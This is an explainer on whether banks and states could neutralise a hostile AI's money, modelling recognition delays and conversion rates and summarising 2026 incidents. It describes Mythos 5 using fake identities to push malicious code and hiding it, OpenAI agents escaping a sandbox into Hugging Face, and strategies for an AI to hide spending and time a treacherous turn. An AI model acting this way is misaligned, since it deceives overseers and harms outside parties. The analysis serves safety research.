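# When institutions turn against a hostile AI: timing and the argument that money is only a claim

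## What is the money-as-claim argument, and where does timing enter?

The money-as-claim argument holds that financial wealth would give a hostile AI little power, because banks, courts and states can refuse to honour it. It responds to a common worry in AI safety that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could grow rich and use the money to take control away from people. A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records, and the bank can stop acting on it. But the bank needs a reason to stop, and it needs that reason before the AI has spent the money.

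### Who has to cooperate

Suppose an AI controls $10 billion: $4 billion in bank deposits, $4 billion in shares and $2 billion in crypto tokens. It tries to buy a warehouse full of computer chips.

The deposits are the simplest case. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), describes money as a kind of IOU. A deposit is a commercial bank's IOU to its customer, and deposits made up 97% of the money the British public held at the end of 2013. To pay for the chips from a deposit, the AI needs its bank to carry out the instruction, a payment system to settle the sum between banks, and the seller's bank to credit the seller. It also needs a person or company to hold the account in their name, and any of these parties can refuse.

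Spending the value of shares takes more steps than spending a deposit. A broker has to take the order, a buyer has to pay, and the proceeds then go into a bank account, where they depend on the same chain as any other deposit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018) defines financial assets as promises of future money payments. If money is itself a promise, they are "promises on promises". Shares also carry votes, which can be used without a sale. A large enough holding gives some control over a company's factories and staff, but only because company law gives the votes effect.

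The argument is harder to apply to tokens. Ordinary money generally has to pass through banks, where governments can monitor payments, halt them or freeze accounts. Decentralised tokens such as bitcoin have no such point of control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that a network of computers processes the transfers, and that in general nobody can freeze a balance or reverse a payment. Some control is possible through exchanges, where people swap tokens for ordinary money, and through firms that hold customers' tokens. Issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency) can also freeze funds, though Marino and Juels think all these controls have limits. If the chip seller accepts bitcoin directly, the AI needs only the seller and the network to complete the purchase.

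### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Financial wealth is a set of claims on other parties.
2. A claim is useful to its holder only while the other parties honour it, or while courts and states make them honour it.
3. Banks, courts and states stop doing this for a holder they recognise as an enemy.
4. So a hostile AI's financial wealth is worth little to it.

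The first premise is close to a definition. Every financial asset is someone else's debt, as McLeay and colleagues put it, so if everyone in an economy pooled their assets and debts, the financial ones would cancel out and leave only things like machinery, land, houses and gold. Bitcoin doesn't fit this premise well, because nobody owes its holder anything. A defender of the argument can instead make the weaker claim that a token buys only what somebody will give for it. That seems right, but then every possible seller would have to refuse the token, not just a handful of banks, which is much harder to organise.

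Philosophers disagree about what sustains money in general. One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Searle, is that money exists because a community collectively accepts it as money. Another is that it persists because it solves a practical problem of exchange. The money-as-claim argument is compatible with both views. It depends on institutions being able to stop cooperating with one holder while money keeps working for everyone else. Banks already do this when they freeze the accounts of suspected money launderers.

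The third premise depends on timing, because institutions can turn an AI away only after they have concluded that it is hostile. Until then, they process its payments like anyone else's. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one stated: once institutions act, the AI can no longer use the wealth it still holds as claims.

### Two objections

One objection is that money spent before recognition keeps its value. Once chips have been delivered, they can run without a bank honouring any claim. McLeay and colleagues note that a machine or a house is not a claim on anyone, so there is no debtor who could default on the AI. Conversion means spending money on things that stay useful without further cooperation from banks or courts.

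Some ways of converting money are more secure than others. Rented computing power is a poor conversion because the provider can cancel the contract. Chips owned by the AI's front company are better, though they still need electricity and a building the police have not entered. A research result is better still, since the AI can keep using it after the laboratory has closed. So the objection is strongest when the AI can buy durable things quickly, and much weaker when it depends on services it has to keep paying for.

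The other objection is that money also keeps its value when the institutions are deceived or captured. A deceived bank honours the AI's claims because it does not know whose they are. A captured institution, whose decisions are steered by the actor it should restrain, may honour them knowingly. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on legal personhood for AI, asserts but does not test one route to capture, in which very rich corporations under AI control use the unrestricted political donations that US law allows to turn wealth into political power. If this works even partly, the AI's wealth weakens the third premise, because the AI can spend it to influence the enforcers.

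Deception and capture do different damage. Deception postpones recognition. Capture can let recognition arrive and still prevent anyone from acting on it.

### Four moments and what institutions can do at each

Recognition here means the point at which an institution able to act concludes that it is dealing with a hostile AI, and not just a faulty tool or a hostile human user. If a developer's safety team works out that its model is hostile but tells nobody with power over the accounts, that doesn't count as recognition, because the money keeps moving. It also doesn't count if a bank blames a human fraudster, because the bank will probably close one account and look for the fraudster while the AI carries on through its other accounts.

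With some invented dates, and an AI that spends $1 billion a month from the start of January, the sequence might look like this:

- **First hostile spending (1 January).** The AI makes its first payment towards the chips.
- **First suspicion (1 March).** A compliance officer notices payments that make no business sense and suspects ordinary fraud. The AI has spent $2 billion.
- **Recognition (1 June).** A financial authority concludes that a hostile AI is directing the payments. The AI has spent $5 billion.
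- **Effective action (1 July).** Orders reach the banks, brokers and exchanges, and the payments stop. The AI has spent $6 billion.

The recognition delay runs from the first moment to the third, which is five months in this case. The further month before effective action also costs money, and this stage could easily take longer if the accounts are in several countries.

Institutions' options on 1 July depend on where the money is. A freeze is an order or decision that stops an owner from using assets but leaves the owner with title. It can reach at most the $4 billion that the AI has not spent, and less if some of that is in tokens that no firm controls. Forfeiture permanently transfers title to the state because the property is tied to a crime. It can follow a freeze, and it can also reach the chips if the authorities find them. Clawback recovers money or property from those who received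 it before the wrongdoing came to light, such as the company that sold the chips. A seller who gave fair value and knew nothing of the wrongdoing has a good defence.

The money-as-claim argument applies best to the $4 billion. It applies much less to the other $6 billion, where the outcome depends on whether the state can find what the AI bought and seize it or make it useless.

### Who holds what

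The money-as-claim argument mostly appears in passing, in comment threads or as a step towards another conclusion, and no canonical paper sets it out. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an online post that makes a strategic case for AI rights, asked whether humans would not simply pass a law to confiscate the wealth of very rich AI systems. The reply was that humans would lose the gains from trading with those systems, and that blockchains can make property hard to seize.

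In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that confiscation can also damage trust in everyone's property. The other forty-nine American states could take roughly $1 trillion in wealth from Alaskans and would win any war over it, but Guive thinks they refrain mainly because total expropriation would destroy that trust. Guive uses this to explain why AIs might leave human property alone, but it also applies to humans deciding whether to confiscate an AI's property. Governments do seize criminals' assets without destroying trust in property, so confiscation should do little damage when the evidence of wrongdoing is strong. When the evidence is thin, a government worried about that trust has a reason to wait longer before acting.

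The closest thing to a scholarly defence is *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, to hold the money and computing power that AI agents use. They reason that an agent can achieve nothing without resources, so whoever controls its resources has leverage over its behaviour. If one of these companies proved misaligned, the law could confiscate its assets and dissolve it.

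Arbel and colleagues also discuss the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI shifts from cooperation to open hostility once it expects to succeed. A company of this kind might bring the turn forward by giving an AI resources it could not otherwise easily gather. They answer that the legal system could at least monitor those resources, that a lawful path to wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other AI-run companies would have their own reasons to defend the legal order. These are reasonable points about incentives, but they do not settle the timing, since a court can confiscate only what it can still reach when it rules, and an AI planning a turn can time it accordingly.

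*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a small game to show why this matters. A misaligned superintelligence needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. The AI gets *E* from trade, *S* from theft that goes unpunished, and −*P* from theft that humans punish, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. Humans lose *H* if they let a theft stand and *C* if they retake the zinc and punish the thief. They will therefore punish theft whenever *C* is smaller than *H*, and an AI that foresees this will trade.

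Thompson initially assumes that the AI cannot evade punishment, but drops this assumption later in the paper. In the game, punishment also follows theft immediately. To add a delay, let *q* be the chance that punishment arrives in time to matter, and let the AI keep the full *S* if it does not. The AI then does better by stealing than by trading when (1 − *q*)*S* − *qP* is greater than *E*, or equivalently when *q* is below (*S* − *E*)/(*S* + *P*). With payoffs of 10 for unpunished theft, 6 for trade and −10 for punished theft, stealing is better when *q* is below one in five. Slow institutions can therefore fail to deter theft even if the penalty is severe.

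On the other side of the debate, writers on AI risk have long counted money as a source of power. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed eleven factors and mechanisms that could decide whether a misaligned AI's bid for power succeeds. Financial resources are one of them, and an AI might get them by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over wealthy actors. The other ten are:

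- capability enhancement
- secrecy
- hacking
- computing power
- automated infrastructure
- human labour
- social influence
- technology development
- coordination between copies of the system
- destructive capacity

Money can buy several of the things on the list, most directly computing power and human labour, but hacking and coordination between copies may need hardly any money. So even if the money-as-claim argument is completely right, it would rule out only some of the routes listed.

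Carlsmith does not treat money as decisive, and the entry on secrecy comes close to the timing problem. Seeking power is harder once humans have detected it and are trying to stop it, so it matters how well an AI can hide its activities, for how long and from whom. Carlsmith expects financial institutions to be among those monitoring it. Carlsmith also notes that manufacturing and technological development can require large, noticeable infrastructure. This somewhat supports the money-as-claim argument, because a chip warehouse is among the purchases most likely to survive a freeze but also among the hardest to hide.

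## How does the delay before recognition change what the money is worth?

The dated example assumed that recognition came on 1 June. Nobody could know the date in advance, so the model below gives recognition some chance of happening each month and estimates how much the AI can expect to have spent by then. The model is this reference's own illustration. Its mathematics is standard, but its inputs are assumptions, and the results are only as reliable as those inputs.

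### A model with two rates

The recognition rate, λ, is the chance per month that recognition occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. The conversion rate, κ, is the share of the remaining money that the AI converts per month. Both stay constant for now. With κ = 0.1, an AI holding $10 billion converts about $1 billion a month at first, then less as the balance shrinks.

In any short interval, the AI might spend a given dollar of that balance (with a chance proportional to κ), or recognition might arrive (with a chance proportional to λ). The ratio of these chances is constant, so the chance that spending comes first is κ/(κ+λ). This holds for every dollar, so κ/(κ+λ) is also the expected share of the fortune that the AI converts before recognition.

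The derivation in symbols is short. After *t* months, a share e^(−κt) of the money is still unspent. Recognition arrives around month *t* with probability density λe^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible dates gives the expected share still unspent at recognition:

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · e^(−κt) dt = λ/(κ+λ)

The rest, κ/(κ+λ), is the converted share. Medical statisticians use the same fraction for "competing risks". *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* (2026), for example, applies it to patients who might have another blood clot or die first.

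The share of its money that the AI converts depends only on the ratio between the two rates. The average delay is 1/λ, and the average time before the AI converts a dollar is 1/κ. If the average delay is twice the average conversion time, the AI converts two thirds of its money, whether the delay is two weeks or two years.

After recognition, institutions immobilise a share *f* of the unspent wealth and take back or disable a share *c* of the converted wealth. The AI therefore keeps:

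[κ/(κ+λ)](1 − c) + [λ/(κ+λ)](1 − f)

The same expression can be rearranged as:

(1 − f) + (f − c) × κ/(κ+λ)

The first term is what the AI would keep if recognition came instantly, which is the situation the money-as-claim argument describes. The second term is the extra value the AI gets from the delay. It would be zero if *c* were as large as *f*, that is, if institutions could take back chips and research results as thoroughly as they freeze accounts. So the delay matters only to the extent that spent money is harder to take back than unspent money is to freeze.

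### A worked example

Suppose the median delay before recognition is 12 months. With a constant rate, the median is ln 2/λ, so λ = 0.693/12, or about 0.058 a month. (The average delay is longer, about 17 months, because a few delays are very long.) Suppose also that institutions freeze 90% of the unspent money (*f* = 0.9) and recover 10% of what the AI has converted (*c* = 0.1). These values are just round numbers, though past frauds offer some evidence on λ, pre-trial freezes on *f* and recovery cases on *c*.

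| Average conversion time | Share converted before recognition | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 86% |
| 3 months | 85% | 78% |
| 6 months | 74% | 69% |
| 12 months | 59% | 57% |
| 24 months | 42% | 44% |
| 60 months | 22% | 28% |

An AI with $10 billion would keep about $7.8 billion if it took an average of 3 months to convert the money, and about $4.4 billion if it took 24 months. Instant recognition would leave it with $1 billion. So even a slow AI would keep much more than the money-as-claim argument suggests, at least with these inputs.

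In the example, halving the median delay to six months helps institutions more than improving freezing or recovery, though only barely against the 3-month spender. Against that spender, halving the delay lowers the share kept by about 9 percentage points, and raising recovery (*c*) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by 8.5. Perfect freezing (*f* = 1) lowers it by only about 1.5 points, because so little is left to freeze. Against the 24-month spender, halving the delay lowers the share by about 12 points, perfect freezing by about 6, and the same improvement in recovery by about 4.

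These are averages over very different outcomes. With a 12-month median, recognition has a one in four chance of coming within five months and a one in four chance of taking more than two years. The 24-month spender would have converted about 19% of its money by five months and 63% by two years. The fast spender's main risk is unusually early recognition. If recognition always came at exactly 12 months, the fast spender would convert 98% of its money instead of 85%.

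An AI may also need its purchases by some deadline, for instance before a rival system is ready, and a deadline hurts a slow spender far more than a fast one. The expected share converted by month τ is κ/(κ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(κ+λ)τ)). With a six-month deadline, this share is 77% for the 3-month spender and 19% for the 24-month spender.

### When spending attracts notice

Large and unusual purchases are one of the things that would give the AI away, so it seems wrong to assume, as we have so far, that spending faster doesn't make recognition more likely. Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, dealt with a similar problem in the economics of crime. In his model, a criminal who offends more often shortens the expected time until detection, so the income from crime has to be discounted at a rate that depends on how often the criminal offends.

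A simple way to add this is to let λ = λ₀ + *a*κ. Here λ₀ is the background chance of recognition, from causes such as a whistleblower or a safety test, and *a* is how strongly spending attracts notice. With *a* = 0.5, an AI that converts 10% of its remaining money a month adds 5 percentage points to the monthly recognition rate. The converted share becomes:

κ/(κ + λ₀ + aκ) = κ/((1 + a)κ + λ₀)

As κ grows, λ₀ matters less, and the share approaches 1/(1+*a*) but never exceeds it. Spending twice as fast halves the time the AI is exposed but doubles the monthly risk from spending, and the two effects cancel. Spending faster therefore helps the AI only by shortening its exposure to the background risk.

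With *a* = 0.5, an AI can expect to convert at most 67% of its money, however fast it spends. If λ₀ stays at 0.058, the 3-month spender converts 60% instead of 85%, and the 24-month spender converts 35% instead of 42%. With *a* = 3, the maximum would be 25%.

The ceiling holds only if monitoring keeps pace with the spending. If the AI could send all its payments in one afternoon, and the banks needed a week to investigate, it would convert everything and the formula would be badly wrong. But notice might also grow more than proportionally with spending, since one huge order probably draws more questions than many small ones. If λ = λ₀ + *b*κ², the AI converts the largest share at κ = √(λ₀/*b*), and going faster lowers that share. With *b* = 0.5, the best average conversion time is about three months and the AI converts about 75%.

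### When waiting pays

An AI could also leave its money invested and spend a larger sum later. Suppose unspent wealth grows at a rate *g* per month, and the AI loses everything it has not yet converted on recognition. A dollar held for *t* months grows to e^(gt), but the AI still has it with probability only e^(−λt), where λ is the monthly rate of recognition. The dollar's expected value is therefore e^((g−λ)t), so waiting increases it only if *g* is greater than λ.

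Patient philanthropists, who invest now to give more later, face the same trade-off. A commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggested subtracting the annual chance of losing control of the assets from their growth rate, so that 5.2% growth with a 1% chance of loss counts as 4.2%.

If λ is constant, an AI gains by waiting only if its wealth doubles in less time than the median delay. With a 12-month median, the wealth must double every year, or grow by about 6% a month, which is far above ordinary investment returns. The US stock market has averaged over 7% a year for a century, doubling about once a decade, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. An AI earning that return would gain by waiting only if the median delay were longer than about ten years.

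The condition is slightly weaker if the AI wouldn't lose all its unspent money on recognition. With partial freezing and recovery, waiting is worthwhile when *g* exceeds λ(*f* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In the worked example, the money would have to double about every thirteen and a half months. The condition is stricter if converted wealth also grows, as it might if the AI rents out its chips or uses them to develop products. Unspent money then has to grow fast enough to make up for both the risk and the missed return on those purchases.

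A bigger caveat is that λ may be much lower while the AI waits. If it invests lawfully and buys nothing suspicious, there may be little for anyone to recognise, and its risk is closer to λ₀ than to the rate it would face while spending. If λ₀ is low enough, even stock market returns would justify waiting for years. The 12-month figure is therefore a reasonable test only once an AI has started to act against people.

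A high risk of being stopped may also encourage an AI to act sooner. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward at every step while it cooperates but faces a fixed chance of being shut down by humans, which works like an extra discount on future rewards. If the AI discounts future rewards by 1% a step, an endless stream of them is worth 100 steps' reward. Adding a 1% chance of shutdown at each step cuts this to about 50. The AI could instead accept a one-time loss to seize control and end the risk, and with these numbers it would do so if the loss were below about 49 steps' reward. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would be. Still, institutions that get better at recognising hostile AIs will recover more money but may also cause some of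 those AIs to move earlier.

### Whether the threat of punishment deters theft

The two rates also determine whether an AI would want to steal. In Thompson's zinc game, the AI gets *S* from unpunished theft, *E* from trade and −*P* from punished theft. Punishment might mean fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access or of a bond the AI had posted.

Thompson solves the game by backward induction, starting from the humans' decision at the end. The threat of punishment works only if humans would want to carry it out once the theft had happened. If punishing the AI would harm them more than the theft did, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal.

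Thompson then drops the assumption that the AI cannot evade punishment and considers an AI strong enough to undo or evade any sanction. In a single encounter, this AI always steals, and Thompson looks to other restraints, such as people moving to the territory of a rival AI. Slow institutions fall between certain punishment and no punishment, because they punish some thefts in time and miss others.

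By the earlier calculation, stealing beats trading only when *q*, the chance that punishment comes in time, is below (*S* − *E*)/(*S* + *P*). With *S* = 100, *E* = 60 and *P* = 50, the threshold is 40/150, or about 27%. Institutions that fail nearly three times out of four could still deter this AI. That is fairly encouraging, but it depends on the AI having a good lawful alternative. If trade were worth only 20, the threshold would rise to 53%.

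In the model of conversion, punishment for stealing money comes in time only if recognition arrives before the AI has converted it, so *q* = λ/(κ+λ). With the 12-month median delay before recognition, *q* reaches 27% when the average conversion time is about 6.3 months. The AI will steal if it can convert the money faster than that, and trade if it can't. But if spending attracts notice, *q* can't fall below *a*/(1+*a*), and any *a* above about 0.36 deters theft however fast the AI converts the money.

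Institutions can try to change *q*, *P* or *E*. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) is the classic source for this kind of calculation, in which an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. A very severe punishment can in principle make up for a small chance of being caught. Raising *P* from 50 to 300 would lower the threshold to 10%. But it's unclear whether institutions can threaten an AI with anything that severe. Shutting it down and taking its assets is close to the most they can do, and a copy running elsewhere might survive.

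Raising *q* looks more promising. With the payoffs above, a given percentage increase in *q* reduces the appeal of theft three times as much as the same percentage increase in *P*, because timely punishment also deprives the AI of what it stole. Davis similarly concluded that a higher probability of detection is more likely to deter human criminals than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever their attitude to risk.

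The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would mainly raise *E*, by improving the AI's lawful alternative. Raising *E* from 60 to 80 would halve the threshold, to 13%. But a company that gives an AI more resources might also make a successful theft more useful to it. If *S* also rose from 100 to 120, the threshold would be 24%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

### What constant rates leave out

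Large purchases are often made in a single payment. An AI that needs twelve months to arrange one has a 50% chance of making it before recognition, and otherwise it converts nothing. In the smooth model, with an average conversion time of twelve months, it converts 59% on average. These figures are close, but an AI that needs the whole amount would care a lot whether it had a 50% chance of converting everything or was nearly certain to convert about half. Incomplete projects are also worth less than they cost. If a chip factory still lacks one essential machine at recognition, it can't make chips, but the formula counts nearly its full price as converted.

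The model also has no delay between recognition and effective action. If a month passes between them, the 3-month spender converts another 28% of its remaining money.

Institutions probably get better at recognition with time. *casebase* (2020), a paper on survival analysis, describes a constant rate as the simplest case and a Weibull model as one that lets the rate rise or fall with time. Suppose the rate of recognition rises in proportion to the months since the first hostile payment, while the median stays at 12 months. The 24-month spender then converts 39% of its money, compared with 42% under a constant rate. The 3-month spender converts 93%, up from 85%, because it does most of its spending while the institutions are still learning. So improvement over time mostly constrains slow AIs, and stopping a fast one requires a reasonable chance of recognition in the first few weeks.

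The most serious omission may be the AI's ability to change its plan when it comes under suspicion. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, analyse a thief who takes small amounts from an account whose balance also fluctuates at random. The account holder sees only the balance, updates the probability that a thief exists, and can pay a fixed cost to shut the thief out. A sudden drop would reveal the theft at once, so the thief takes money gradually, and more slowly as suspicion rises. If the cost of shutting the thief out is low enough, the account holder acts when suspicion reaches a definite level, which works out at about 68% in one of their numerical examples. If the cost is higher, the account holder acts at random moments, at a rate that increases with suspicion.

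This suggests that a careful AI might stay hidden for longer than a constant λ implies, but only by converting less each month. How much it should hold back depends on how patient it is. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, studies a player with a hidden advantage, like the Allies after they broke the Enigma cipher, whose opponent ends the game once the player has succeeded suspiciously often. A very patient player holds back enough to keep the game going forever, while a very impatient one takes what it can and accepts the cut-off. For a player in between, the best plan can be to fail on purpose for a while and then exploit the advantage. Wang's opponent follows a fixed rule and never suspects that the failures are deliberate, but a real financial investigator might.

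An AI that expects recognition soon has much less reason for restraint. If it notices the first suspicion three months before recognition and switches to a 3-month average conversion time, it can convert 63% of its remaining money.

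## When would institutions first see an AI as hostile?

The model treats recognition as an event that occurs at a certain rate. In practice, people have to infer hostility from evidence, and a misaligned AI that understands its position has good reason not to give them any.

### Why good behaviour might prove little

Developers can test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this approach could fail with a sufficiently intelligent system, and called the failure the treacherous turn. John Danaher, writing on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), thought the chapter containing this argument was the book's most important but expected critics to find weak points in its reasoning.

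The argument starts with an AI whose goals conflict with its developers' and which is weak enough for them to shut down or retrain. If it reveals its goals, it loses the chance to pursue them. So it cooperates, and does so more convincingly as it gets better at working out what the developers want to see. Once nobody can stop it, it gains nothing by cooperating, and it pursues its own goals without warning.

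Bostrom also describes a scenario in which experience misleads people. For years, simple AI systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, so developers conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. This is true of the systems they have seen, but it stops being true once an AI is smart enough to behave well for strategic reasons.

Passing a safety test may be weak evidence that an AI is harmless if a hostile AI would know how to behave during the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of being hostile and that a harmless AI passes each independent safety test 99% of the time. If a hostile AI passed each test only half the time, ten passes in a row would cut the chance of hostility to about 0.01%. If a hostile AI knew how to behave and passed 97% of the time, the same ten passes would cut it only to about 8%.

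A clean financial record has the same weakness. An AI that intends to turn on people later could run a profitable company for years, pay its suppliers and taxes, and satisfy every bank. Its first hostile payment might look like the thousands before it. In the earlier model, λ would stay close to its background level until the AI acted openly, and the AI could do most of its conversion before then.

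The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed in 2016. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, he thought that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. A post co-written by Armstrong gives a more formal version of this scenario, sometimes called the "sordid stumble", in which an AI without desirable values will reveal this through its behaviour before it can deceive people about it. If so, institutions could recognise the AI as hostile before it has much money, and the delay might be close to zero.

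Goertzel's point seems plausible for weak systems that have to keep up a deception across everything they do, but it is less convincing about money. To keep a bank account, an AI only has to look like an ordinary customer, not fake human values in general. Human fraudsters manage this, sometimes for years. A stumble also helps only if people interpret it correctly, and everyone watching could mistake behaviour that reveals bad values for a bug.

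### Five steps from anomaly to action

Before institutions act against a hostile AI's money, people have to get through roughly five steps.

1. **Notice an anomaly.** A payment, login or data transfer looks wrong to a person or a monitoring system.
2. **Rule out error.** Most anomalies have dull causes, such as a wrong setting or a badly worded instruction.
3. **Rule out a human culprit.** A person could have told the AI to do it, or could be using it as cover.
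4. **Decide that the fault extends beyond one instance.** An AI can run as many copies at once, so stopping one of them may leave the others free to spend.
5. **Act.** Someone with authority over the accounts has to give the order, and the banks have to carry it out.

Recognition is complete once people have done the first four steps. Having to do them in sequence favours the AI, even if the average delay stays the same. If each step takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 1/μ months, the expected share of the money still unspent at recognition is (μ/(μ+κ))⁴. With steps averaging three months each, an AI with a 3-month average conversion time would be expected to convert 94% of its money before recognition. With a single constant rate of recognition and the same 12-month average delay, it would convert 80%. For an AI with a 24-month conversion time, the figures are 38% and 33%.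 The faster-spending AI gains more because all four steps are very unlikely to be finished in the first few weeks.

Institutions can shorten this process by working on several steps at the same time, or by acting before completing them all. A bank that suspects ordinary fraud can block a payment immediately, but the AI's other accounts stay open.

Institutions' reactions to several events in 2026 give some idea of how long the steps take, because the models involved did things a hostile AI might also do. None of the events involved an AI with a fortune, and the models seem to have been trying to complete tasks that people had set them.

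### What happened at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), in July 2026 AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks, over 122 runs. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

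In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it said that in several cases the model came close to succeeding.

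The conduct began on 25 July and went unnoticed for about three days, until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started to review the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI could act this fast because it had two advantages that a financial regulator would usually lack. The agents were running on its own machines, and AISI had set their task, so it had no human culprit to look for.

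Error was harder to rule out because it was part of the explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But in other runs, the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed.

It took months to work out how far the problem extended. AISI first scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar conduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described such attacks by a newer OpenAI model, which carried them out more often than its predecessors did. The full investigation followed on 23 October.

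In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer.

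With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. An institution that suspects an AI might start by asking it about its conduct, but these results suggest that the answer would be a poor guide to what the AI does next.

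Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model conveniently concludes that its approach is acceptable. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as a file that any human who codes with AI might have. The reruns were in fact simulations, so a model that suspected this had less reason to hold back. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation.

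AISI and Anthropic both took the conduct seriously. AISI (2026) called it "a serious incident" and examined it as a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to act reliably as people intended. Anthropic's first statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. By October its assessment was harsher. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarised the conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also stressed that the test ran with internet access on and safeguards off, and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

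AISI responded by improving its testing. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Some newer Anthropic models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which made no attacks in their reruns. That would be a mild version of Bostrom's problem, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if it results from the model noticing the test. The incident otherwise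 looks more like Goertzel's stumble, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive people before it was good enough at it, and a careful maintainer caught it.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them solve their test. The technical report that OpenAI later published shows how often its staff saw part of the problem without putting the parts together:

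- **Late May.** Agents get disallowed internet access during training, and an internal team notices some of this.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advise that they needn't stop the run.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and fix the weaknesses they know about.
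- **7 July.** OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations.
- **8 July.** Agents reach the public internet by exploiting a different weakness.
- **11–13 July.** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19–20 July.** OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and starts to contain it.

On 27 June, OpenAI already knew that its own agents were responsible for the odd activity, so it had no outside culprit to rule out. It did not understand how far the behaviour extended. Agents in separate runs had been leaving each other messages and sharing what they found, but the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not see the significance of this. They dealt with a compromised service, and agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

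Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly identified an autonomous system of AI agents behind the intrusion, but the company did not know which model powered them. It considered a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and either would normally suggest a human attacker behind the agents. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the company went to the police before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. It learned this only because OpenAI made the connection and told it. A hostile AI running on rented computers would have no developer to come forward and identify it.

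### How long the delays were

Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, which dated from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

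The table applies these delays to an AI that takes an average of three months to convert its money. The delays cover only the time until the tester or developer connected the conduct to the AI, and recognition requires more than that connection.

| Event | Conduct began | Connected to the AI | Delay | Money converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | 3% |
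| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days | 12% |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | about 7 months | about 90% |

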